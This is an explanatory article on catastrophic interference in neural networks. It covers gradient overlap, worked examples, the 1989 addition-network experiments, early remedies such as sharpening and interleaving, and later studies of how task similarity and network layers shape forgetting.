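# Catastrophic interference in neural networks: why shared components lead to overwriting

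## What overwriting is and why shared weights make it possible

Catastrophic interference occurs when an artificial neural network loses something it has learned well because it is trained on something else. The loss can happen within a few rounds of training. The name goes back to 1989, when the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that a small network lost the addition facts it had learned. Most researchers now call the problem catastrophic forgetting. It hinders continual learning, which is learning bit by bit from a stream of data whose make-up changes over time. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes continual learning as natural for the human brain but very hard for neural networks.

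Interference is any harm that learning one task does to performance on another. Catastrophic forgetting is a large, fast loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on new ones. Overwriting is interference that changes the stored knowledge itself, rather than making it hard to retrieve. A network can therefore forget a task, meaning that it gives wrong answers, without any overwriting.

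### Weights, layers and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes numbers as input, such as the pixels of an image or codes for the words of a sentence, and the weights determine which numbers it outputs for each input. The simplest network multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. More complex networks put hidden units between input and output. A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinearity, such as one that replaces every negative sum with zero. A feedforward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), applies layers of these units to each input in a fixed order. The pattern of activity that an input produces across the hidden units is called the input's hidden representation.

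In a feedforward layer, every input passes through the same weights. Attention computes from the input which information to pass on and how strongly. *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility* (Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts, 2026) uses a simple kind of attention that multiplies the outputs of a feedforward layer by factors computed from a task cue. A factor near zero almost removes a unit's output. Large language models alternate attention layers with feedforward layers. The attention layers have their own weights, which training also changes.

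Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. The procedure compares the network's output on an example with the right answer and turns the difference into a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with the next example or small batch. Each calculation uses only the examples in the current batch. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, calls the update oblivious to past knowledge, which does harm only when the mix of data shifts. The step changes a weight even if an older task also depends on it. A shared component is any weight, hidden unit, direction in a representation or module that more than one task uses.

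### The first-order rule

To measure how much a training step on one example changes the answer to another, let f(A) and f(B) be the network's outputs on examples A and B, and let y be the right answer on B. The loss is half the squared difference between f(B) and y.

The rate at which this loss changes with the output is the prediction error, f(B) − y, as *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) points out. The gradient ∇f(B) lists how fast the output on B changes with each weight. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the prediction error times ∇f(B), so a step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weights by η × (y − f(B)) × ∇f(B).

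Now turn to A. For a small change in the weights, the output on A moves by the sum, over all weights, of how much each weight matters to A times how far that weight went. That sum is the inner product of ∇f(A) with the weight change, so:

change in f(A) ≈ η × (y − f(B)) × ⟨∇f(A), ∇f(B)⟩

A training step on B changes the answer on A by the step size times B's error times the gradient overlap of A and B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, collects these overlaps for all pairs of training examples into a matrix called the empirical neural tangent kernel. If the overlap is zero, the step on B does not change the answer on A, however large B's error was.

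The rule also covers classifiers, which output a probability for each category. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives a version with one extra factor, which rebalances the probabilities so that they still sum to one. In Ren's example with handwritten digits, one deliberately large training step on an image of a "4" also raised the probability of the answer "4" for an image of a "9", but hardly changed the predictions for a "0". A 4 and a 9 are similar inputs to the network, and the overlap measures that similarity.

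For the weights of a single layer, the overlap is the similarity between the patterns that A and B send into the layer, multiplied by the similarity between their outputs' sensitivities to the layer's units. Similar hidden representations therefore produce large overlap, unless later layers use them quite differently. An attention gate that closes a unit for A sets A's sensitivity to that unit to zero, which removes the unit's contribution to the overlap, though the weights that compute the gate still contribute. The method in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) aims to permit only weight changes that give zero when multiplied by the old task's incoming patterns, so that each layer responds to the old task as before.

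The rule is "first-order" because it leaves out terms that grow with the square of the step size. Ren argues that these terms are negligible for one small step. They may not be negligible over thousands of steps, since the gradients change as the weights move. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) therefore treats gradient overlap as a local diagnostic of conflict, not as a complete theory of forgetting. The rule also leaves out weight decay, a part of many training recipes that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* that weight decay can fade features the new task never touches.

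### A worked example

Forgetting can occur in a model with only two weights. Suppose the model's output is the first weight times the first input number plus the second weight times the second. With weights (1, 0), it outputs 1 for the input A = (1, 0), which is correct. Now it must learn to output −0.4 for B = (0.6, 0.8), where it currently outputs 0.6.

In a linear model the gradient of the output is the input, so the gradient overlap of A and B is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The error to correct on B is −1. A step size of 1 corrects it exactly, because B has length 1, and the weights become (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8). The output on B is now −0.4, as required. The output on A has changed by 1 × (−1) × 0.6 = −0.6, from 1 to 0.4.

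This was the smallest change to the weights that would fit the new task. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) bases its analysis on the fact that, in a linear model with more weights than it needs, gradient descent run to convergence reaches the weights that fit the new task and are closest to the old weights. The weights (1, −1.25) answer both A and B correctly, but they are 1.25 from the starting point instead of 1. The model therefore had the capacity for both tasks, and it forgot the old one because gradient descent led to the closer weights.

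Going back and forth between the tasks repairs the damage:

| Stage | Weights | Answer on A (should be 1) | Answer on B (should be −0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learned | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| then B | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| A again | (1, −0.8) | 1 | −0.04 |
| B again | (0.784, −1.088) | 0.784 | −0.4 |
| Solution for both | (1, −1.25) | 1 | −0.4 |

The answer on A is off by 0.6 after the first pass and by 0.216 after the second. Each further pass multiplies the error by 0.36, the square of the overlap. Evron and colleagues prove more generally that forgetting shrinks towards zero when one setting of the weights can solve all the tasks and the tasks return in a fixed cycle or in random order. They also construct sequences in which each task comes only once and the model loses almost everything it learned earlier, even though such a setting exists.

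Evron and colleagues also show that two linear tasks are guaranteed not to interfere, whatever their correct answers, only when every angle between the input directions they use is 0 or 90 degrees. At 90 degrees the directions don't overlap. At 0 degrees they overlap completely, but if one set of weights can satisfy both tasks, learning the first leaves nothing to correct for the second. After a single pass through the tasks, forgetting can occur at the angles in between, where task B overlaps with task A but still requires changes to the weights. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) had implied that more similar tasks carry a higher risk of forgetting. Evron and colleagues attribute that conclusion to a loose upper bound, and find that nearly identical tasks become the worst case only after many repetitions.

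### Why the same overlap helps and harms

If the same model starts untrained, with weights (0, 0), and the right answer is 1 on both A and B, training on B alone gives weights (0.6, 0.8). The answer on A rises from 0 to 0.6, even though the model has never seen A. This is transfer, the help that earlier learning gives to a new task, and it comes from the same overlap of 0.6 that caused the damage earlier.

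In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) define transfer and interference by the inner product of two examples' loss gradients. The examples transfer to each other when it is positive and interfere when it is negative. A loss gradient is the error times the output gradient, so the overlap between output gradients determines how strongly two examples are coupled, while the errors help determine whether the coupling helps or harms. Sharing more weights raises the potential for both transfer and interference.

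When a network has learned a task perfectly, its error on that task is zero, so the gradient of the task's loss is also zero and new training has no first-order effect on that loss. Störk shows that, for squared loss, the remaining effect is half the average squared change in the network's outputs on that task, which is 0.5 × 0.6², or 0.18, in the worked example. This quantity is never negative, so new training can only raise the task's loss or leave it unchanged.

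Real tasks are rarely learned that well, and in language models the sign of the product is informative about forgetting. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) sorted questions into those a model already answered correctly and those it got wrong, then trained the model on the second group. Among the mastered questions whose gradients opposed those of the new material, it compared the most strongly opposed third with the least opposed third and found the forgetting mostly in the former. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a similar pattern in representations. Training on new facts about subjects named with random identifiers, which overlap little with real entities, lowered accuracy on old facts by at most 4 percentage points, even at the largest scale tested. Subjects with meaningful names reduced it far more, and the overlap measured before training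 predicted the ranking of the losses.

One way to prevent overwriting is to remove the overlap. If the two-weight model coded B as (0, 1) instead, learning the answer −0.4 would give weights (1, −0.4) and leave the answer to A unchanged. But nothing learned on A would help with B. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a choice between compositional and conjunctive representations. A compositional representation codes the parts of a task separately so that other tasks can reuse them, while a conjunctive representation codes each combination as a unit. For example, suppose each task pairs a feature to look at (colour or shape) with a finger to respond with. A network with a compositional code uses the same representation of "colour" for every finger, so it may be able to do a new task that recombines parts it has already learned. A network with a conjunctive code must learn the new combination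 from scratch, but doing so leaves the old combinations intact.

### The stability-plasticity dilemma

Stability is how well a network still performs earlier tasks after new learning, and plasticity is how readily it learns something new. A learner needs both, but the obvious ways to increase one reduce the other. This is the stability-plasticity dilemma, which Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg described in the 1980s.

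The first-order rule also gives the change that a step on B makes to the answer on B, using the same formula with B in both places. Dividing the change on A by the change on B cancels the step size and the error, so for each unit of correction on B, the answer on A moves by the overlap of A with B divided by the overlap of B with itself. In the example, this ratio is 0.6. Smaller steps slow the learning and the damage in equal proportion, so they do not improve the ratio.

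*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) stresses that a stable network can still change. Freezing a network would prevent forgetting, but it would also prevent learning. The paper counts a later drop in performance as a failure of stability only if new learning has damaged an ability that is still useful, so a network that stops giving last year's exchange rate has not failed.

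*Not all solutions are created equal*, a 2026 study of deep linear networks, goes further and argues that the dilemma need not apply to a network as a whole, because many weight settings compute the same function. This is true in the two-weight model, where any weights of the form (1, anything) answer A correctly and one of them also answers B. The dilemma therefore arises when the learning procedure has no term that steers it towards settings that preserve the old answers, not from a limit on what networks can hold. Plain gradient descent on new data has no such term.

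### Learning in sequence and learning in a mix

In sequential learning, a network trains on one task and then the next, without returning to the earlier data. In mixed, or joint, multi-task training, examples of all tasks appear throughout. When a step on B pushes the answer on A away from its target in a mix, A has an error again, and the next step on A pushes the answer back. Replay, which mixes some examples of earlier tasks into training on a new one, brings part of that correction into sequential learning. Tasks can still interfere in a mix if they pull a shared weight in opposite directions, and if no setting suits both, training ends in a compromise.

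The gap between sequential and mixed training overstates forgetting, because part of it is knowledge that the sequentially trained network never formed. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) show this in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*. They trained a small feedforward network to tell odd digits from even ones on clean images, and then small digits from large ones on noisy images. They tested whether it could tell odd from even on noisy images. To rule out forgetting, they kept a copy of the network after each task and let a simple classifier use both copies. This did better than plain sequential training, but a network that saw the data of both tasks together did better still. Skill with noise carried over to the odd-even task only when the two kinds of data were present at once. Training on all the data together had the same advantage even when they just split one dataset into four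 random pieces.

Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting in that the network can no longer learn new things well, however much it remembers. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models of up to 314 million weights (not counting the table that encodes words) repeatedly on eight languages in turn. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a ninth language, recorded how fast its error fell, and discarded the copy. The two smallest models became slower at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle, and a model of 83 million weights only after the seventh. The largest improved by more than 1.5 percent before it too began to decline. They also found loss of plasticity when all the languages came in a constant mix, so abrupt changes of task are not needed to cause it.

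### Measuring what a network has lost

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) introduced the standard way to measure how learning one task affects performance on others. Researchers test the network on all the tasks after it learns each one and record the accuracies in a table. Backward transfer is the final accuracy on each earlier task minus the accuracy just after learning it, averaged over those tasks. If a network scores 98% on task 1 just after learning it and 60% after learning task 2, backward transfer is −38 percentage points. A large negative value indicates catastrophic forgetting, and a positive value means that later learning helped with earlier tasks. Forward transfer measures how learning a task affects performance on tasks the network has not yet learned.

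These figures measure outputs, which can go wrong for more than one reason. Suppose a hidden unit is active for cats and silent for dogs, and an output weight turns its activity into the answer "cat". If later training reverses the sign of that weight, the network calls every cat a dog. On equal numbers of cats and dogs, its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, no better than guessing, even though the hidden unit still separates the two as well as before. Masip and colleagues draw this distinction more generally by treating each feature as a direction in the hidden activity. If new training turns that direction towards those of other features, or shrinks it while it overlaps with them, the feature becomes harder to distinguish and later layers cannot recover the lost information. If the direction only moves and later layers still read the old one, realigning those layers restores performance.

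To check how much a network's hidden representations retain about an old task, researchers use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen representations with data from that task. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) defines representation forgetting as the drop in the probe's accuracy after the network learns a new task. This drop is often much smaller than the drop in the network's own accuracy. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reports that in image classifiers, a linear translation of the new representations back to the old ones restored most of the lost performance. The recovery declined somewhat as the networks learned more tasks, which suggests that some information was also erased.

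Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, tracked both processes in one experiment. They trained small language models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then trained them further (fine-tuned them) on sequences that used only some of its rules, half of them in the main setting. The deleted rules' share of the output soon fell from about one half to nearly zero. Yet when a deleted rule appeared in the text the models had to continue, they still interpreted it correctly, and its hidden representation stayed almost the same as that of an equivalent rule still in use. The representations drifted apart and the ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training. The time to the first change was inversely proportional to the step size, and the time to the second was inversely proportional to its square, as would happen if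 random noise in the updates accumulated. For a long time, then, someone testing only the outputs would have wrongly concluded that the models had lost the deleted rules. Some language models even recover old facts without further training on them.

Probes can also err in the other direction, by overstating what the network has retained. A probe is trained on labelled examples of the old task, so some of its accuracy may come from that training, and even an untrained network's hidden units carry some usable information about the input. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) addresses this objection with a second test, which retrains only the network's final classifier, keeps everything beneath it frozen, and measures how much of the old performance returns.

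## The addition network of 1989: learning the twos erases the ones

In the late 1980s many psychologists modelled human learning with small feedforward networks trained by backpropagation, which computes the gradient layer by layer from the output back to the input. Most of these networks saw every item throughout training, but people often learn in stages, as when a child learns easy sums before hard ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen therefore taught a network one set of addition facts and then another.

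Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the network with 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units in a row of twelve, so 1 and 2 shared two units, 1 and 3 shared one, and 1 and 4 shared none. The input had two such rows for the digits to be added and four more units for the arithmetic operation. The output had one row for the tens digit and one for the ones digit. An answer counted as correct if the output pattern was closer to the code for the right number than to the code for any other.

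The "ones" were the 17 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. The "twos" were the 17 corresponding sums with a 2 in them. McCloskey and Cohen trained the network on the ones until every output unit was within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes, and then switched to the twos. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos and to 30% after two. It was about 20% by the fifth pass, 1% by the tenth, and zero by the fifteenth. Accuracy also fell sharply at first on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, even though they belonged to both sets.

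The network had enough capacity for both sets, since it learned all the addition facts when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them from the start. But the way it coded numbers made the two sets hard to keep apart. The sums 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 each switch on seven input units, six of which are the same. Their answers differ, so training on 2 + 5 has to correct errors, and it does this largely by changing weights that 1 + 5 also uses.

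### The word lists

Arithmetic facts resemble one another, and McCloskey and Cohen had no human data for this exact schedule. Their second experiment copied Barnes and Underwood's 1959 study of human memory, which McLaren describes clearly in *APECS* (1993). People learned eight pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", until they got them all right. Then they learned a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives, such as "dax" with "keen". Once they knew more than 90% of the second list, they could still recall about half of the first.

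The network received a syllable and a pattern that marked the list, and had to produce the adjective. The list pattern gave it enough information to keep the lists apart, but it still lost the first list. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, point out that the first list was almost entirely gone before the network got a single item of the second list right. When tested on the first list, the network tended to produce patterns like the second list's adjectives.

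McCloskey and Cohen tried to reduce the forgetting by changing the number of hidden units and the learning rate, training longer on the first list, freezing some of the weights, and setting the output targets to 0 and 1 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. None of these brought it anywhere near the human level. Hetherington and Seidenberg found much the same interference in the addition network with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units.

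Roger Ratcliff independently reached a similar result in *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (1990). He used encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input at the output. The model treats an item as studied if the network reproduces it well. Ratcliff presented items one after another, as in a memory experiment, and the network quickly lost well-learned items as it learned new ones. Items learned in groups were retained better than items learned singly, but the losses were still large, and adding hidden units did not help.

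Ratcliff also found that the networks got worse at telling studied items from new ones as they learned, or improved and then got worse, whereas people usually get better with more study. Sharkey and Sharkey later described an extreme form of this problem, which they named catastrophic remembering. A network that has learned to copy enough patterns may end up copying any input, so its output no longer distinguishes studied items from new ones.

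Later research has kept the basic finding, and van de Ven and colleagues still cited the early papers for it in 2024.

### Overlap as the cause

In a distributed representation, many hidden units help code each input, and each unit helps code many inputs. The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1991) that forgetting follows directly from the overlap between these codes, and this became the standard explanation.

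French measured the overlap of two hidden representations by taking the smaller of the two activations at each unit and averaging over the units. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3. For (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), the overlap is zero, and learning the second pattern does not change the output weights used by the first.

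A lookup table stores each item separately, so learning a new item doesn't overwrite old ones, but the table can't provide information about items it hasn't stored. McClelland and colleagues show the benefit of overlap using a network designed by David Rumelhart, which completes statements about plants and animals such as "a robin can …". After the network had learned about robins and canaries, they taught it that a sparrow is a bird while continuing the rest of its training. The network gave "sparrow" a hidden representation close to those of the other two birds, so it also correctly completed statements about what a sparrow has and can do when the answer was the same for robins and canaries. It did this using the same kind of shared weights that were overwritten in the addition network.

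French looked for a compromise in which each input would strongly activate a few hidden units and barely activate the rest. His method, activation sharpening, adds a step before ordinary backpropagation in each round of training. This step moves the k most active hidden units a fraction α of the way towards 1, and all the others the same fraction of the way towards 0. With α = 0.2, a unit at 0.6 that is among the k rises to 0.68, and a unit at 0.5 that is not falls to 0.4. The difference between the old and new activations then serves as an error signal for the weights between the input and hidden layers, so the same input tends to produce the sharper pattern next time.

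The test network had eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. After it learned eleven associations and then a twelfth, French counted the cycles of retraining needed to relearn one of the original eleven. French averaged the counts over twenty runs, stopping any run that had not finished by 500 cycles.

| Hidden units sharpened | Cycles to relearn an old association |
|---|---|
| None (standard backpropagation) | 330 |
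| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

French suggested choosing the smallest k that allows more combinations of k units than there are items to store. With eight hidden units, k = 1 allows 8 combinations, which is too few for eleven associations, and k = 2 allows 28. The best result in the table is at k = 2. However, French reports that the network did very badly when first retested on the old association, and measured the benefit in relearning time. Sharpening therefore sped up relearning but did not prevent the loss.

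French expected sharpening to harm generalization, since it forces the input through a narrower code, and wrote that "you can't have it both ways", but did not measure the harm. *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French's report on a 1993 workshop, describes simulations by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky in which sharpening reduced interference without making generalization worse. Generalization did get worse when a method removed the overlap by narrowing the range of inputs to which each hidden unit responds. So some methods did reduce interference at the expense of generalization, but French's claim that this is inevitable was too strong.

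Sharpening had a different limit. It failed on large sets of items because a code with only a few active units offers too few distinct patterns. French therefore turned to representations that spread over many units but stayed well apart. He used a second network to learn a prototype for each kind of answer, and pulled the first network's hidden representations towards these prototypes. He also states the diagnosis more exactly in the workshop report than in the 1991 paper: forgetting is worst when high overlap coincides with a large output error, the two factors that the first-order rule multiplies.

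### Savings and pretraining

Hetherington and Seidenberg accepted the result but objected to the word "catastrophic". In their replication, which used 16 ones and 16 twos with no sum in common, the number of ones answered correctly fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five. To test whether the knowledge was really gone, they used a measure called savings, from the nineteenth-century memory researcher Hermann Ebbinghaus. Savings is the difference in speed between relearning a forgotten list and learning a new one. If relearning is faster, some memory of the old list remained.

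After 40 passes through the ones and 40 through the twos, the network trained on the ones again, together with the threes, which it had never seen. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five. The network did about as well on the threes over those five passes, so the rapid rise alone isn't good evidence that it remembered the ones. Over 25 passes, though, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, while a network trained on both sets from scratch learned them equally easily. Training on the twos had therefore not completely erased what the network had learned about the ones.

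Their second objection concerned the training schedule. In schools, a worksheet on new problems usually includes some old ones. Hetherington and Seidenberg imitated this with five stages that gradually brought in new sums while phasing out the old. The network last practised the ones problems in the fourth stage, and it still got 91% of them right after 35 further passes, which contained 2,730 trials on other problems. Similarly, 20 trials on "pint" damaged a word-reading network's pronunciation of "tint", but two reminders of "tint" more than repaired it.

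These results matter for how well such networks model children, and the objection is fair on that question. But a network that cannot see its old examples again still has the problem, because both the reminders and the overlapping stages require those examples. Later work also found cases in which relearning was slow, so savings don't always occur. The distinction between failing to produce an answer and having lost the information has held up better, and modern tests of language models have given it new support.

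Another objection was that real learners do not start from random weights. At the 1993 workshop, Phil Hetherington reported that first training a network on a large body of similar items could virtually eliminate the interference. Hetherington argued that prior knowledge leads the network to code new items with less overlap among them than an untrained network would. In a regular domain such as English spelling, there is also a simpler reason to expect the effect. A network that has learned the regularities already gets much of a new item right, so it has less error to correct. Under the first-order rule, either less overlap or less error would be enough to reduce forgetting, and the two may well work together.

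Neither reason is likely to help much with the arbitrary pairs of the word-list experiment, which have no regularity to learn in advance. Pretraining does help large models a great deal, though. *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* compares pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch, for both images and language. The large pretrained networks forget significantly less, and their advantage grows with the size of the model and of the pretraining data.

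### Why interleaving works

McClelland and colleagues explain that interleaving, or mixing, old and new items helps because each item causes small weight changes, and those that suit many items add up over time, while those that suit one item at another's expense tend to cancel out. The weights therefore come to reflect the structure that all the items share.

In McLaren's small simulation of the word lists, a network that has seen only the first list can connect "dax" with "regal" more or less directly. To learn "keen" it must then suppress "regal", which destroys the old connection. If the lists alternate, the network has to settle on weights that produce "regal" only when "dax" and the marker for list 1 are both present, and learning list 2 leaves such a solution intact. McLaren then changed the learning rule so that the network would reach this kind of solution without alternation. The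 new rule assigns a hidden unit to each pair and then almost stops changing that unit's output weights. After the network learned two-pair lists in sequence, every answer was closer to the correct word than to any other. Giving each pair its own unit is a conjunctive code, which suits arbitrary pairs but would be a poor way to learn about related things such as birds.

McClelland and colleagues took Rumelhart's network, already trained on facts about plants and animals, and introduced the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. In focused learning, they presented only the penguin facts, repeatedly. The network learned them quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, and its answers about other birds became much worse. In interleaved learning, they added the penguin to the full set of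 facts and kept the learning rate the same. The network took far longer to learn the penguin facts and progressed more slowly even per presentation of the penguin, but its other knowledge hardly suffered. It had time to adjust its representations of similar animals to accommodate the exception.

### A fast and a slow learning system

Interleaving is slow, and an animal often has to remember something after one experience. McClelland and colleagues proposed that the mammalian brain handles this with two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, stores a new experience quickly. It then reinstates the experience many times in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changing the connections there a little each time. Because these repetitions are mixed with other experiences, the neocortex gets interleaved training on an event that occurred only once. On this view,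 the neocortex learns slowly because fast changes there would interfere with existing knowledge, as focused learning of the penguin facts did.

McClelland and colleagues preferred this to a single network with less overlap, because reducing overlap gives up some of the sharing that lets the neocortex learn general structure. Their main evidence came from amnesia. People with damage to the hippocampal system have great difficulty forming new memories of facts and events, and lose recent ones, while very old memories appear to survive. In severe cases the loss reaches back 15 years or more. In two studies, rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience later performed at chance on a test of it, while rats damaged later did much better. Simple decay cannot explain why the older memories were stronger. Recordings from rats also showed that hippocampal cells repeated patterns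 of joint activity from exploration during later sleep. McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that in 1995 there was little direct evidence linking this activity to the neocortex.

The proposal was difficult to apply to artificial networks because someone must keep the old examples to interleave them. In the same year Robins published a method that doesn't require them. Before new training starts, one feeds random inputs to the network, records its outputs, and mixes these input-output pairs with the new material. The pairs approximate what the network already computes, so training on them protects the old knowledge, though less well than the original examples would. By 1997 French, and independently Ans and Rousset, had built two-network systems that forgot gradually. One network learned new material, the other stored old knowledge, and they passed such patterns back and forth. Replaying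 stored or generated examples is still used to reduce forgetting.

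## Two tasks of adjustable similarity: when reuse does most damage

The addition network suggests that similarity between tasks can increase forgetting, since its two sets of sums interfered largely because they looked so alike. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) found that image classifiers forgot most when the two tasks were moderately similar. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) reproduced the pattern in a network simple enough to analyse exactly, and *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) explained it by what happens to individual hidden units. The idea that intermediate similarity is worst comes mainly from these three papers, and researchers have since examined it in people as well as networks.

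### One student and two teachers

In a teacher-student experiment, a fixed network with random weights (the teacher) supplies the right answers, and another network (the student) learns to reproduce them. The experimenter can make two tasks as similar as they like by choosing the teachers' weights. In the simplest version that Lee and colleagues studied, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two. The student learns from teacher 1 and then from teacher 2. It gets a fresh random input at every step, so it cannot memorise examples.

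The student uses the same hidden units for both tasks but has separate output weights for each. Training on task 2 doesn't change the output weights for task 1, so all the forgetting comes from changes to the weights between the inputs and the hidden units. The student also has enough hidden units to learn both tasks, because it can use a separate one for each teacher.

Task similarity, V, is the cosine of the angle between the two teachers' incoming weights. At V = 1 the teachers' hidden units respond identically to every input. At V = 0 the weights are at right angles, and the activity of one teacher's unit carries no information about the other's.

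### Reusing one unit or recruiting another

By the end of task 1, one of the student's units had aligned almost fully with teacher 1 and the other was nearly silent. The student could then learn task 2 by reusing the trained unit, recruiting the nearly silent one, or doing some of both.

At V = 1, where the two tasks are identical, the student reused the trained unit and left the other mostly idle. The trained unit moved away from its old position for a while after the switch and then came back, and in the end the student forgot little of task 1. The unit probably moves because the output weights for task 2 start from scratch. The student therefore makes errors even on an identical task, and gradient descent corrects them partly by changing the shared weights.

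At V = 0 the student used the idle unit, which grew and aligned with teacher 2. The trained unit hardly changed, so the student again forgot little.

At intermediate similarity, the trained unit turned part of the way towards teacher 2, and the idle unit made up the difference. But the output for task 1 still relied on the trained unit pointing in its old direction, so the error on task 1 rose more than at either extreme. A solution without any loss was possible using the idle unit, but, as in the two-weight model, gradient descent did not reach it.

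The learning rule helps explain why the network's choice between reusing the trained unit and recruiting the idle one depends on similarity. An output weight grows when its hidden unit's activity correlates with the remaining error, and the unit's incoming weights change in proportion to its output weight. At V = 0, the trained unit's activity is unrelated to teacher 2's answers, so its new output weight should grow little, and little of the gradient reaches its incoming weights. At higher V, the unit is immediately useful for task 2, so its output weight grows and its incoming weights start to change. In the simulations, the trained unit moved faster right after the switch when V was higher, and the idle unit moved more slowly.

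The cost of reuse runs the other way. Suppose the trained unit turned all the way to teacher 2. For weights of unit length, the error on task 1 would then be

1/3 − (2/π) × arcsin(V/2)

which is 0.33 at V = 0, 0.17 at V = 0.5 and zero at V = 1. A network that answered zero to every input would have an error of 0.17. Complete reuse would therefore be most harmful for unrelated tasks, but that is where the student reuses least. For nearly identical tasks it reuses the unit freely and the cost is small. Only in the middle are the amount of reuse and its cost both substantial.

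Lee and colleagues call this the Maslow's hammer hypothesis, after the psychologist Abraham Maslow's remark that someone whose only tool is a hammer is tempted to treat everything as a nail.

### The same pattern in image classifiers

To test the hypothesis on real images, Lee and colleagues trained a network with eight hidden units on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network first learned to distinguish two categories of clothing, then trained on blends of those pictures with pictures from another pair of categories. The larger the share of the original pictures in the blend, the more similar the two tasks were. Error on the first task was again highest at intermediate similarity.

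They measured a unit's importance by how much the error rose when they silenced it. One or two of the eight units dominated after the first task. The more similar the second task was, the more it tended to depend on the same units, as the hypothesis predicts. This was a trend across 200 runs that varied a lot, so it supports the account less precisely than the two-unit student does.

Ramasesh and colleagues came to the question through two results that seemed to conflict, with similarity between tasks reducing forgetting in one experiment and increasing it in the other. Both experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten categories. In the first, a network that had learned to tell two vehicles apart forgot less when it next learned two more vehicles than when it learned two animals. In the second, a network learned deer, dogs, ships and trucks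 together, then trained on cats and horses. It generally lost more accuracy on deer and dogs than on ships and trucks.

They argue that this happens because similarity depends on how the network codes the images as well as on the images themselves. A network trained only on vehicles has not learned to code animals differently, so both new tasks are fairly similar to the old one, with the animal task somewhat less so. A network trained on both has learned to code them differently, which protects what it learned about vehicles when it trains on more animals. To test this, Ramasesh and colleagues added an "other" category to the first task, made up of pictures from categories in neither task. This encouraged the network to code unfamiliar pictures differently, and it forgot less. Keeping the extra category, they then blended the second task with the first in varying proportions and found the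 most forgetting at intermediate blends.

The mathematical account freezes every layer below the last after task 1 and applies the first-order rule to the last layer. If the two tasks' features do not overlap, learning task 2 does not change the answers to task 1. If the tasks are identical, there are no errors to correct. Tasks of intermediate similarity have both overlapping features and errors to correct, so they interfere the most.

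### Which layers lose the old task

The two-unit student has only one layer that can cause forgetting. To find where forgetting arises in deeper networks, Ramasesh and colleagues trained three standard kinds of image classifier on five CIFAR-10 categories and then on the other five, with separate outputs for the two tasks. They compared each layer's activity on the same images before and after training on the second task. Activity had changed little in the layers near the input and a lot in those near the output.

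Two interventions suggested that forgetting came mainly from changes in the higher layers. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task barely affected how well the networks learned it. After the second task, resetting the highest layers (apart from the output weights) to their values from before that task restored much of the accuracy on the first. Resetting the same number of layers from the bottom helped far less. Giving each task its own copy of the top two blocks of layers also prevented much of the forgetting, while making the networks wider had little effect.

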